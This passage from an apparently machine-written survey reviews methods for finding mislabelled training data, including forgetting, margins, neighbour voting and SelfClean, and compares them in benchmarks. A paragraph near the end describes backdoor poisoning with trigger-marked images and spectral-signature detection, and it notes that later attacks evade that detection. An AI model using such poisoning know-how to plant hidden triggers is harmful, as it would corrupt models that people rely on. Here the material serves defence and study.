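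Counting how often a model forgets a label during ordinary training worked worst in the tests by Maini and colleagues. The count scored 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 on CIFAR-100, where it did worse than guessing. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) had found mislabelled images among the most forgotten, but Maini and colleagues suggest that the network learns many wrong labels so late that it has little time left to forget them.

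Uniform noise is also relatively easy to detect. *Late Stopping* (2023), which removes the labels that a network learns last, describes errors that are missed because some images look so much like typical members of the wrong class that the wrong label is easier to learn than the right one. These images have low loss and are learned early, so their training records look normal.

### Rare instances look like errors

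The assumption also fails in the other direction, because a correct label can be slow to learn when few other instances resemble the one it belongs to. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains this theoretically by treating each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds in flight or birds half hidden by leaves. Many real datasets have a *long tail*, meaning many subpopulations that are each rare, so a training set contains many instances that are the only one of their kind. A model can only memorise the labels of these instances, because nothing else in the data predicts them.

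Some of these lone instances are outliers that have no bearing on future cases. Others belong to a subpopulation that makes up about one in *n* of all cases, where *n* is the size of the training set, and memorising the one example helps with all future members. It is impossible to tell from a single example which kind it is. In Feldman's numerical illustration, 50,000 instances are drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, and the *i*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the instances are then the only ones from their subpopulations. A learning algorithm that fits none of them has an error rate roughly 7 percentage points above the best achievable. Deleting them would presumably raise the error rate by about as much.

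Feldman's argument also limits what a model's disagreement with a label can prove. If a mislabelled cat image resembles hundreds of correctly labelled ones, those images are evidence against its label. But if nothing else in the dataset is similar to an example, its given label is the only evidence of its class, and slow learning shows only that the example is unusual.

In experiments, *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that the instances a network memorises include mislabelled ones and outliers, but also ones that significantly improve its accuracy on similar test images. Self-influence is high for all of them. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that the useful ones, unlike the others, have a large influence on at least one test instance. Checking for this requires correctly labelled test data that include the rare subpopulation.

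Training-record scores can also make correct labels look wrong across a whole class. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) divided classes into groups, each with half as many training images per class as the one before. The smallest classes had the highest loss and the lowest confidence, although their labels were unchanged. *Learning from Noisy Labels for Long-tailed Data via Optimal Transport* (2024) reports that the losses of correct labels in rare classes overlap with those of wrong labels in common ones.

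### What automatic removal costs

Maini and colleagues found that removing the CIFAR-10 images a network had learned last reduced test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. With added label noise, removing the last-learned images did little better than random removal, even though they included many mislabeled images.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), a privacy study, tests a filter that removes the instances a model is most likely to memorise, so that the model does not reveal them. The data were coloured handwritten digits, with most even digits in one colour and most odd digits in the other. The filter removed more of the digits in the less common colour for their class, and the model then did worse on those groups, even though no labels had changed. In an audit without the filter, the measured leakage was 1.145 for an added digit from a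 minority group and 0.043 for one from a majority group. The study concludes that the bias is partly inherent in any method that targets memorisation. The filter was designed for privacy, but it selects by a property closely related to the one used to find wrong labels.

Methods that keep all the data and reduce the effect of suspicious labels have a similar weakness. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) used a dataset with a 30% minority group to test training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels. The predicted probabilities remained reliable for the majority until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but became less reliable for the minority even at low error rates.

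These results are a reason not to delete instances without a human check. They are a weaker objection to using the same scores for review, where a rare but correct instance takes up a few seconds of a reviewer's time and stays in the dataset. Another reason for caution comes from Swayamdipta and colleagues, who trained a model on only the hardest-to-learn third of WinoGrande. It reached 87.2% accuracy on a separate test set, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on everything and 85.6% for one trained on a random third.

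### Whether forgetting separates rare instances from errors

Maini and colleagues designed second-split forgetting to solve this problem. If a cat in the first half of the data is labelled "dog", training on the many correctly labelled cats in the second half soon changes the model's prediction for it to "cat". For a correctly labelled dog of a rare breed, nothing in the second half contradicts the label, so the model's prediction should change only slowly.

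They tested the idea by merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones, each with five subgroups of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. The size of an image's subgroup strongly affected when the network learned the image but hardly affected when it forgot it. In simulated data with groups of only a few instances, the network forgot wrong labels quickly and rare instances slowly. Deleting the earliest-forgotten images from CIFAR-10 also did less harm than random deletion, even without added noise.

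This evidence does not cover Feldman's lone instances, which have no similar images with the same label. Even the smallest subgroups had about 16 such images in each half. The subgroup test also included no added label errors, so it does not show that a single ranking separates rare images from wrong labels.

The proof covers linear models and assumes that the second half contains no wrong labels or rare instances. Even under these assumptions, the model eventually forgets the rare instances too. The proof shows that there is a period when it has forgotten the wrong labels and not yet the rare instances, but a user has to find that period. The network forgets nothing if the learning rate is very low, and everything if it is very high.

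An image can be forgotten early even when its label is correct. In one of the paper's examples, Maini and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horses from aeroplanes, and the first images it forgot included aeroplanes on green backgrounds and horses against a blue sky. They present this as a way to discover that a model relies on backgrounds, and it is useful for that. But deleting the earliest-forgotten images would have removed correctly labelled examples that could teach the model to ignore the background.

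### Recent detectors

Newer methods combine several signals from the training record. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) starts with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the classes. Entropy tends to fall during training for correctly labelled images and stay high for mislabelled ones. But two images of harmless moles, one correctly labelled but hard to recognise and the other mislabelled as melanoma, had nearly identical entropy curves. The method therefore also tracks how often the model's prediction matches the given label. Predictions for mislabelled images mostly disagree with the label throughout training, while predictions for hard but correctly labelled images switch between agreeing and disagreeing. Tracking agreement therefore helps only with hard images that the model sometimes classifies correctly.

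Often the training record is unavailable, because the buyer of a trained model receives only the final version. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how much information is lost. They trained image models on data with human-made or simulated label errors until the models had fitted 99–100% of the wrong labels. On a version of CIFAR-10 where people had mislabelled 39.4% of the images examined, the model's predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the labels after two epochs but only 0.6% after forty.

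Their remedy uses the shape of the gradient instead of its size. The gradient for an instance contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the given label. Memorisation drives this factor towards zero, and self-influence in the final model shrinks with it. Dividing the gradient by its own size cancels the factor:

$$q(x, y) = \frac{\lvert \nabla \ell(x, y) \rvert}{\lVert \nabla \ell(x, y) \rVert_1}$$

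The result shows which parameters the instance would change, regardless of how large the change is. The method compares this pattern with the average pattern of each class, then relabels the instance as the most similar other class and recomputes the pattern. If the new label fits better than the old one, the method flags the instance.

Across 22 noisy image settings, this score ranked a wrong label above a correct one 94.9% of the time on average. TracIn, which had access to the checkpoints, reached 93.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The final model therefore still contains much of the evidence that a training record would provide. Wrong labels were even easier to find with a single checkpoint from the second epoch than with the final model. A long record may be unnecessary if someone saves the right early checkpoint, although the results for deer and trucks in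 the TracIn experiment suggest that the best checkpoint varies by class.

Most of the errors that the new method misses are plausible. In a version of CIFAR-100 with human labels, it found 54% of the errors that put an image in the wrong broad group of classes, but only 28% of those within the right group. In a test with 1,000 classes, it found 97% of the labels that the researchers had changed to a random species and 49% of those changed to a related one.

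## Outliers and neighbours in feature space

The methods covered so far use a model's predictions, losses or gradients to assess a label. Another family uses the instance's position relative to other instances. Before a neural network computes its logits, it turns each instance into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called *features*. These numbers are the instance's coordinates in a *feature space*, where similar instances tend to lie close together.

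Two different tests use these positions. *Outlier scoring* measures how far an instance lies from the others with its label. *Neighbour voting* checks whether the instances nearest to it carry a different label. The tests can disagree, as in these invented cases:

| Photograph | Far from others with its label | Nearest neighbours have another label |
|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled "dog" | yes | yes |
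| Hairless dog labelled "dog" | yes | no |
| Wolf labelled "husky" | no | yes |

An outlier score compares an instance with only one class. It can show that a hairless dog looks unlike most dogs, but not that another label would fit better.

### Distance to the class mean

The simplest outlier score is the distance between an instance and the average of its class:

$$s(x, y) = \lVert f(x) - \mu_y \rVert$$

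Here *f*(*x*) is the list of features and μ is the mean of these lists over all instances with the given label *y*. Reviewers start with the instances farthest from μ. Mislabelled instances also shift the mean, but only slightly when they are rare. If 3% of a class's instances are mislabelled, the mean moves 3% of the way towards them.

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Detection for Improved Data Quality and Diversity in Dialog Systems*, applied this score to short requests to a chatbot, each labelled with what the customer wants. They took the features from existing sentence encoders, so they did not have to train anything. In one test, they mixed sentences from other categories into each category. In the other, crowd workers paraphrased banking requests, and the researchers read every sentence and found 51 real errors, or about 2%. The table compares these with inserted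 errors at the same rate:

| Order of review | Average precision, inserted | Average precision, real | Errors in top tenth, inserted | Errors in top tenth, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, best single encoder | 0.50 | 0.37 | 83% | 38% |
| Distance, averaged word vectors | 0.17 | 0.33 | 41% | 33% |
| Shortest sentence first | 0.05 | 0.27 | 13% | 27% |
| Random | 0.04 | 0.06 | 9% | 4% |

On the real errors, the best encoder found less than half as many in the top tenth of the list. It also did only modestly better than sorting by length, which worked because the wrong sentences were shorter, averaging six words or word parts compared with eight for the correct ones. The two tests used different sentences, which may explain some of the difference.

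One of the easy errors was "No checkbox, more?", given as a request to order more cheques. A harder one was "How much money do my banks", which reads like a valid question about a balance until the last word. "How much money do I have available" was labelled as a question about withdrawal limits, although it is closer to a question about the balance. The score does not use that closeness, because it ignores where the balance questions lie.

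Larson and colleagues call correctly labelled outliers "unique" and consider them especially valuable. They gave these sentences to crowd workers as prompts for further paraphrases, which produced more varied wording, such as "ABA" for a bank's routing number. Classifiers trained on ordinary paraphrases got 80–83% of the varied sentences right, while those trained on the varied set got 98% right and did as well as the others on ordinary sentences.

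### Voting among the nearest neighbours

Neighbour voting goes back to work by Wilson in 1972. Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, combined it with features from models that had never seen the suspect labels:

1. Compute the features with a model trained on other data, or on the same images without their labels.
2. For each instance, find the *k* nearest other instances.
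3. Count the labels of these neighbours together with the instance's own label.
4. Flag the instance if the most common label differs from the given one.

Suppose a photograph is labelled "dog", but four of its five nearest neighbours are labelled "cat" and the fifth "dog". Counting the photograph's own label, the vote is four to two for "cat", so the method flags the label and proposes "cat" instead.

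The method depends on what Zhu and colleagues call *clusterability*. A dataset is (*k*, δ)-clusterable if an instance and its *k* nearest neighbours share the same true class with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Errors in the neighbours' labels must also be independent and occur at the same rates. Their labels can then serve as repeated labels of a single instance, which Liu's proof requires for recovering the error process. Like the other methods, the vote fails where most labels in a region are wrong, as can happen in RVL-CDIP.

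Suppose there are two classes and each label independently has a 40% chance of being wrong. If an instance's five neighbours all share its true class, at least four of the six labels, including the instance's own, are right only 54% of the time. With 20 neighbours that all share the true class, a majority of the labels is right 83% of the time. But a larger neighbourhood is more likely to include another class. If all five neighbours share the true class 80% of the time, the majority vote is right at least 44% of the time (0.8 × 54.4%). Using 20 neighbours raises this minimum only if all 20 share the true class at least 53% of the time.

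Zhu and colleagues used ten neighbours. At a more typical noise level of 5%, six labels from the same class are enough to give the right answer 99.8% of the time, so in most datasets neighbours from another class are the greater danger.

A second version of the method ranks the instances within each given label. An instance's score is the share of its neighbours' labels that match its own, divided by the Euclidean length of the vector of shares for all classes. A label with 40% support against 60% for one other class scores 0.55, while a label with 34% support against 33% for each of two others scores 0.59. The first is more suspicious despite its higher support, because a single alternative has clearly more. The method also uses agreement among neighbours to estimate how many labels in each class are wrong, and flags that many of the lowest-scoring instances.

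The researchers tested both versions on photographs labelled by crowd workers, who got about 16% of the labels wrong in CIFAR-10 and 40% in CIFAR-100. The table gives F1 scores. In the first two columns, confident learning and TracIn used a network trained on the noisy labels, and the neighbour methods used one trained on the images without labels. In the last two columns, all the methods started from the features of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions.

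| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, CLIP | CIFAR-100, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | 56% | 65% | 70% | 68% |
| TracIn | 55% | 62% | 82% | 79% |
| Neighbour vote | 82% | 73% | 87% | 76% |
| Neighbour ranking | 83% | 75% | 87% | 79% |

Much of the neighbour ranking's advantage in the first two columns comes from the features. When every method uses CLIP features, TracIn comes close to the neighbour ranking on CIFAR-10 and matches it on CIFAR-100. The neighbour ranking also does not need strict clusterability. With CLIP features, only 64% of the CIFAR-10 images and 20% of the CIFAR-100 images had neighbours that all shared their true class, but a vote can still be correct when a few neighbours belong to other classes.

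Some scores based on neighbours ignore the given label. Klie and colleagues describe one that uses entropy to measure how mixed the neighbours' labels are. A photograph labelled "dog" whose neighbours are all labelled "cat" has an entropy of zero, so the score does not flag it. It is better suited to finding boundary regions and ambiguous instances.

### Telling unusual instances from mislabelled ones

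SelfClean, a method for image collections, keeps the two questions apart. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, give each image one score for being off-topic, meaning that it got into the dataset by mistake, and another for having a wrong label. The label score compares the distance to the nearest image with the same label, *m*₌, with the distance to the nearest image with a different one, *m*≠:

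$$s = \frac{m_{\neq}^2}{m_{=}^2 + m_{\neq}^2}$$

A low score suggests that the label may be wrong. A cat labelled "dog" that lies 0.1 from the nearest cat and 0.3 from the nearest other image labelled "dog" scores 0.10. A correctly labelled hairless dog that lies 0.5 from the nearest other dog and 0.6 from the nearest image with a different label scores 0.59, even though it is farther from the other dogs than the mislabelled cat is.

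The score relies on one neighbour of each kind, which makes it sensitive to duplicates. If the dataset contains two nearly identical photographs of the cat, both labelled "dog", each has a neighbour with the same label at almost no distance, so both score close to 1 and look correctly labelled. SelfClean also searches for near duplicates, so a reviewer can find such pairs through that search.

Distance scores and neighbour voting can give different results when a class has several subtypes. Suppose the class "bird" contains 900 garden birds and 100 penguins, all correctly labelled. The class average lies close to the garden birds, so the distance score may put all 100 penguins at the top of the list. Neighbour voting does not flag them, because penguins mostly have other penguins as neighbours.

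This protection disappears when the subtype is very small. With ten neighbours, a group of five penguins can supply only five of the 11 votes for "bird". If the other six neighbours all carry the label "whale", the method flags all five penguins. A lone instance of the kind Feldman describes would lose such a vote unless its nearest neighbours belong to other subtypes of its own class.

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) compares the two tests on 870,514 apps. The label records whether an app had disappeared from the store by a second observation. Researchers use it as a proxy when predicting which apps break the store's rules, but it is a poor one because developers also withdraw harmless apps. The features included each app's permissions, rating and downloads.

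The study looked for outliers with Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random until each app is alone and counts the splits, since unusual apps take fewer to isolate. The study ran the method separately on each label and set it to flag 5% of the apps, or 43,527. It also flagged apps whose label disagreed with a vote of their five nearest neighbours, which came to 232,125 apps, or 27%.

The researchers then trained a classifier on each flagged group alone and measured how well it ranked the apps in the test set. On this measure, random ranking scores 0.50, and a classifier trained on the unfiltered data scored 0.80. The classifier trained on the outliers scored 0.60, and the one trained on the apps outvoted by their neighbours scored 0.36.

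The first result suggests that most of the outliers are unusual apps whose labels follow the normal pattern. The second is weaker evidence of wrong labels than it may seem. Neighbour voting selects apps whose labels differ from those of most similar apps, so a classifier trained on them would tend to rank the test set backwards even if every label were correct. There is also no record of why any app disappeared, so Dobles Montalvan and colleagues call the flagged apps candidates. Apps with different labels overlap heavily in this feature space, which makes clusterability a poor assumption here.

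### Adaptive Label Error Detection

A third approach describes the position and spread of each class with a probability curve and checks which curve fits the instance better. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, designed such a method for medical images with two classes:

1. Train an image network on the noisy labels and take its features from just before the final layer, typically about a thousand numbers per image.
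2. Reduce them to a few numbers. One is the position along the line between the two class means, and the others are positions along randomly chosen directions. This step removes much of the noise.
3. Fit a multidimensional normal distribution (a Gaussian) to each class, with a technique that limits the influence of outlying points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other random directions, ten times in all, and average the resulting likelihoods.
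5. Divide the likelihood of the image under the other class by its likelihood under the given class. Flag the label if the ratio is above 2.

In symbols, the method flags an image with reduced features *z* if

$$\Lambda(z) = \frac{f_{\text{other}}(z)}{f_{\text{given}}(z)} > 2$$

Suppose a single number describes each chest X-ray, with healthy ones centred on 0, pneumonia cases centred on 4, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. An X-ray labelled "healthy" at position 3 is about 55 times as likely under the pneumonia distribution as under the healthy one, so the method flags it. One at −5 is an extreme outlier among the healthy X-rays, but it is even farther from the pneumonia cases, so the method doesn't flag it.

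This protection for unusual instances depends on the two classes having similar spreads. If the pneumonia cases had a standard deviation of 3, the X-ray at −5 would be about 1,000 times as likely under the pneumonia curve as under the healthy curve. The method would then flag it, even though it lies on the opposite side of the healthy group from the pneumonia cases.

Chaudhry and colleagues reversed a random 5% of the labels in four datasets and compared their method with confident learning. These are the results for one of the two network designs, which had been pretrained on ordinary photographs:

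| Dataset | Recall: confident learning | Recall: new method | Precision: confident learning | Precision: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 42% | 85% | 94% | 84% |
| BreastMNIST (breast scans) | 0% | 7% | 0% | 29% |
| RetinaMNIST (eye photographs) | 14% | 47% | 26% | 32% |
| BloodMNIST (two types of blood cell) | 29% | 91% | 100% | 96% |

The new method found far more errors with modestly lower precision on two of the datasets. A version of confident learning that uses features had recall in between, at 53% on the chest X-rays and 38% on the blood cells. But according to the researchers, confident learning often *ranked* the images about as well as the new method. Much of the difference therefore comes from where each method stops flagging, and would be smaller for a reviewer working down a ranked list.

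Both methods failed on the breast scans. The training set had only 546 images, with about 27 errors, and the new method found two of them on average. In the retina data, the researchers had merged several severities of diabetic eye disease into one class, which a single Gaussian may describe poorly.

When the networks were trained from scratch, the new method's precision fell from 84% to 57% on the chest X-rays and from 96% to 78% on the blood cells. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that pretraining on a large dataset produces compact, roughly Gaussian classes, while training only on a small, noisy dataset does not.

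They also tested whether cleaning improves a classifier. They reversed 10% of the labels in the chest X-ray data, removed the images that each method flagged, and retrained a pretrained network. Over 50 trials, the new method reduced errors on a clean test set by 33.8%, compared with 13.5% for confident learning with features and 6.2% for ordinary confident learning. This supports their view that, in large datasets, missing an error does more harm than discarding a correct example. However, the result comes from one dataset with randomly reversed labels.

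With more than two classes, the method has to compare each class with all the others combined. That combined group necessarily contains many subtypes, so a single Gaussian is unlikely to fit it well.

### How the choice of features changes the answer

All these tests assume that the features reflect the distinction the labels make, but a model trained for another purpose may have learned to ignore that distinction. Zhu and colleagues trained a network on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and used its features to find label errors in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The F1 score was 98% on CIFAR-10 but only 61% on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes the network had never learned to separate. Flagging every CIFAR-100 label would have scored 57%, because about 40% were wrong.

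Outlier scores have the same weakness. When Gröger and colleagues added X-rays to a collection of ordinary photographs, ImageNet features ranked an X-ray as more out of place than a photograph only 11% of the time. Features learned without labels from the contaminated collection did so 98% of the time.

Training on the suspect labels makes the features relevant to the task, but as the network memorises a cat labelled "dog", it moves the cat's features towards those of the dogs. The cat then sits among the dogs, where it is neither an outlier nor surrounded by other cats. Li and colleagues measured this on the version of CIFAR-10 in which 39.4% of the labels examined were wrong. A vote of ten neighbours disagreed with 45% of the labels after two epochs of training but only 9% after forty. Across their noisy datasets, once the network had fitted the wrong labels, the nearest other class was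 the true one for at most 8% of the mislabelled examples.

Chaudhry and colleagues take their features from a network trained on the suspect labels, so their method is exposed to this effect. They argue that the layers before the last memorise errors less readily. They also limit training to 16 epochs for pretrained networks and keep the version that performs best on validation data. Li and colleagues found that memorisation changes the final features more than those of earlier layers. The training limit probably matters, because when they restricted their own detector to the final features and predictions, it ranked a wrong label above a correct one 96% of the time after two epochs but only 65% at the end of training.

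### Deliberately corrupted labels

Attackers introduce some wrong labels deliberately. In a *backdoor attack*, someone adds training images that carry a small mark and a chosen wrong label, so that the trained model gives that label to any image with the mark. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for these images within each class. They find the direction in feature space along which the class varies most, remove the instances farthest from the mean in that direction, and retrain. This assumes that the corrupted instances share a direction that sets them apart. If 5% of a class is corrupted, their proof requires a gap of about 11 standard deviations between the means of the corrupted and correct instances. On CIFAR-10, the method removed many, and often all, of the corrupted images. But later attacks do not always leave such a gap. *Hidden Trigger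 Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that the method found no corrupted images for most of the pairs of classes tested, because they lay among the correct ones in feature space. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) develops the method further for models trained on program code.

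## Comparative tests of the methods on the same data

Researchers who propose a detection method usually compare it with only one or two others, on datasets and models they chose. A few studies have compared many methods under the same conditions. Their rankings sometimes conflict, mostly because the studies used different errors, models and measures, but the studies agree that randomly inserted errors are usually easier to find than real ones.

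### Taking the methods apart

Pickler and colleagues treat each method as a combination of three choices:

- *Source of the predictions*: a model that trained on the instance (in-sample) or one that did not (out-of-sample).
- *Measure of disagreement*: the loss, the logit margin, or simply whether the predicted class differs from the given label.
- *Aggregation*: take the measure at the last epoch, average it over all epochs, or average the predicted probabilities over all epochs and then compute the measure once.

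Area under the margin, for example, combines in-sample predictions, the logit margin and an average over epochs. The researchers also tested eight combinations that they had not found in earlier work. The most reliable was the margin of the mean probabilities:

$$s(x, y) = \ln \bar p_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} \ln \bar p_k(x)$$

Here *p̄*ₖ is the predicted probability of class *k*, averaged over the epochs, and *y* is the given label. As with the ordinary margin, a low score suggests an error.

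This score can differ a lot from the mean of the margins. Suppose there are two classes, and the given label has a probability of 0.4 in three epochs and 0.9999 in the fourth, after the model has memorised it. The mean of the four margins is 2.0, which suggests that the label is correct. The mean probability is 0.55, which gives a margin of only 0.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so one very confident epoch has less influence on this score.

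### Miss rates for inserted and real errors

Pickler and colleagues gave every method a review budget equal to the number of wrong labels and measured the share of wrong labels it missed. A fixed budget would make it hard to compare datasets with different error rates. If reviewers checked 10% of the labels and 40% were wrong, even a perfect ranking would miss three quarters of the errors.

They tested 17 combinations of dataset and noise, covering images and tables of measurements. "Paired" noise turns each class into one particular other class. CIFAR-10N has the CIFAR-10 images with labels from three crowd workers each. Its "aggregate" version uses the majority label, and its "worst" version uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one. Clothing1M and Food-101N contain photographs with labels from the web. These are the miss rates, with the noise rate in each heading:

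| Method | CIFAR-10, uniform (20%) | CIFAR-10, paired (20%) | CIFAR-10N, aggregate (9%) | CIFAR-10N, worst (40%) | Clothing1M (38%) | Food-101N (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the last epoch | 9% | 13% | 34% | 16% | 32% | 44% |
| Mean margin | 7% | 8% | 24% | 13% | 29% | 38% |
| Margin of mean probabilities | 7% | 6% | 23% | 13% | 28% | 35% |
| Plain disagreement | 9% | 33% | 30% | 17% | 33% | 44% |
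| Confident learning, count matrix | 24% | 23% | 52% | 28% | 42% | 66% |
| Confident learning, prune by class | 9% | 33% | 37% | 17% | 38% | 45% |
| Confident learning, prune by noise rate | 15% | 24% | 42% | 21% | 38% | 60% |

The methods in the first three rows use in-sample predictions, and the others use out-of-sample predictions. Plain disagreement, the baseline of the confident-learning family, ranks the labels it flags by their predicted probability.

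The margin of the mean probabilities was best or close to best in most settings. On Food-101N, the loss of the mean probabilities did slightly better, with a miss rate of 33%.

Human errors seem to be missed about twice as often as inserted ones in the fairest comparison, which uses the same images, the same network design and similar noise rates. The best method missed 12.6% of the human errors in the "worst" version of CIFAR-10N, where 40% of the labels are wrong. Under uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the best method missed 7.1% of the errors at a noise rate of 20% and 5.6% at 50%.

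The 23% for the aggregate labels can't be compared with a result for uniform noise at the same rate, because nobody tested uniform noise at 9%. The low noise rate may partly explain the figure. But a majority vote also removes most errors made by only one worker, so most of the remaining errors were made by at least two. Chong and colleagues also found that loss ranking helped least with mistakes that most crowd workers shared.

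One class in Clothing1M has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, so the methods' basic assumption fails there. Most methods did no better on that class than random selection.

The share of labels still wrong after the review depends on the dataset's original error rate as well as the miss rate. Missing 28% of the errors in Clothing1M leaves about 11% of all labels wrong, while missing 23% in the aggregate version of CIFAR-10N leaves about 2%.

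The logit margin usually did better than the loss, most clearly under paired noise. On CIFAR-100 with 20% paired noise, averaging the loss over the epochs missed 47% of the errors, while averaging the margin missed 22%. Suppose a bird labelled "dog" gets probabilities of 0.35 for "dog" and 0.60 for "bird", and an unusual but correctly labelled dog gets 0.30 for "dog" and at most 0.10 for any other class. Ranking by loss puts the dog first for review because its loss is higher (1.20 against 1.05), whereas ranking by margin puts the bird first because its margin is lower (−0.54 against 1.10).

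More elaborate methods were less dependable. CTRL, which groups instances by the shape of their loss curves, found the most errors on four of the seven tabular datasets. But on the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, its standard version missed 38% of the errors, three times as many as the best method.

The fixed budget puts confident learning at a disadvantage because the method does not rank the labels it leaves unflagged. If it flags fewer labels than the budget allows, the test fills the remaining places at random. Pickler and colleagues therefore also compared three of its variants with the margin of the mean probabilities, setting the budget each time to the number of labels the variant flagged. The margin missed fewer errors in all the image tests. On Food-101N, it missed 24% of the errors and pruning by class missed 34%.

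### Pre-trained models, imperfect reviewers and unknown noise rates

Pickler and colleagues excluded pre-trained models and outside data so that every method had the same information. This makes the comparison fair, but many developers have a pre-trained model. CLIP features made TracIn much more accurate in tests by Zhu and colleagues, so the ranking might be different with good features.

The benchmark also assumes that reviewers correct every wrong label they see and never change a correct one. Pickler and colleagues argue that reviewers' mistakes would affect all methods proportionally, provided the mistakes do not depend on the method. That condition is doubtful because reviewers see different instances under each method, and a method that ranks many ambiguous images at the top will probably lead to more mistakes.

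Nobody knows the noise rate in advance. If a team believes that 10% of its labels are wrong and reviews only that share, it will miss half of the errors when the true figure is 20%, even with a perfect ranking. Larson and Leach found that confident learning underestimated the noise rate on RVL-CDIP.

### Eighteen methods on text

Klie and colleagues reimplemented 18 methods and ran them on nine English datasets. The labels apply to whole texts in three datasets, to single words (parts of speech) in two, and to phrases, such as names, in four. In ATIS, SST and GUM, a program created errors by replacing about 5% of the labels at random. In the Plank collection, two annotators relabelled 500 tweets, and a word counts as an error if their labels for it differ. People had corrected the other five datasets by hand.

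The table gives F1 scores for two flaggers and average precision (AP) for two scorers. A random ranking has an AP close to the share of wrong labels, which is 24% for Companies and between 2% and 12% for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Labels | Errors | Plain disagreement (F1) | Confident learning (F1) | Label probability (AP) | Label probability averaged over epochs (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
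| ATIS | texts | inserted | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| SST | texts | inserted | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| IMDB | texts | real | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| GUM | words | inserted | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Plank | words | disagreements | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| CoNLL-2003 | phrases | real | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Companies | phrases | real | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Flights | phrases | real | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
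| Forex | phrases | real | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Simple methods based on a model's predictions did well for all three kinds of labels. Plain disagreement matched or beat confident learning on every dataset except GUM. For labels on whole texts, methods that track the model during training did about as well as the label probability or better. Combining several rankings gave more even results across datasets, but required running every method that produced them.

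Klie and colleagues conclude that inserted errors are easier to find than real ones. Their results clearly support this for ATIS and GUM but not for SST, where the scores resemble those for the real errors in IMDB. In SST, where each review sentence is labelled positive or negative, confident learning flagged at least 19% of the labels, although only 4.9% were wrong. If a model often misjudges correctly labelled sentences, even random errors are hard to find among its false alarms.

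Some weak results are due to the exact form of a score. Ranking by "prediction margin" did no better than chance on the inserted errors, although margins performed best in the image tests. The version that Klie and colleagues tested subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest and ignores the given label. If a model assigns a 95% probability to a photograph showing a cat, the score is high whether the label is "cat" or "dog". Their nearest-neighbour score also ignores the given label, and it had an average precision of only 0.13 on ATIS. The distance to the class mean uses the label, but it scored no higher than 0.16 on datasets other than Companies.

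Tests on the real errors favour some methods because of how researchers found those errors. Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to find the errors in IMDB, and Reiss and colleagues used ensembles of weaker models for CoNLL-2003. Any error that these searches missed counts as a correct label, so flagging it lowers a method's measured precision.

The CoNLL-2003 results show signs of this. Klie and colleagues sorted the dataset's 293 wrong labels by how many methods detected them, and separated clear errors from inconsistencies, such as sports teams labelled sometimes as locations and sometimes as organisations. The ensemble method of Reiss and colleagues detected 65% of the clear errors that few methods found, and no other method detected more than 17% of them.

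Inconsistencies were harder to find than clear errors and made up about three quarters of the hardest group. In the middle group, ranking by label probability found 94% of the clear errors and 36% of the inconsistencies. *Label entropy*, which measures how much the labels of the same word or phrase vary, found none of the clear errors and 63% of the inconsistencies. A model can learn an inconsistency if it is common enough, but counting labels reveals it directly.

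### When cross-validation helps

The two studies seem to contradict each other on cross-validation. Pickler and colleagues found that out-of-sample predictions usually made the margin less accurate. Under paired noise on CIFAR-10, the miss rate of the mean margin rose from 8% to 19%. They suggest this happens because each model trains on less data and because a model that is more confident than the others can dominate the combined ranking. Klie and colleagues recommend cross-validation. Without it, the recall of confident learning fell by 63 percentage points on IMDB and 82 on SST.

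Memorisation explains most of the difference. Klie and colleagues used the final predictions of models trained on the same labels being checked, and the models had memorised many of those labels. Pickler and colleagues chose the number of epochs by validation accuracy, which usually stopped training before the networks had memorised much.

In three of their tabular datasets, the networks had memorised many wrong labels, and cross-validation helped methods that use a single epoch. On one of these datasets, which records human activities, it lowered the miss rate of the last-epoch margin from 32% to 26%, but the mean margin missed only 8% without cross-validation. In the text results, the averaged label probability in the table also performed well on most datasets without cross-validation, since it comes from a single training run.

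Confident learning needs more care because it uses one set of predictions and its thresholds depend on the size of the predicted probabilities. On the aggregate labels of CIFAR-10N, using out-of-sample predictions cut the miss rate of pruning by class from 77% to 37%. But they did not help every variant on every dataset, and plain disagreement did slightly better with in-sample predictions under uniform noise.

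### When calibration helps

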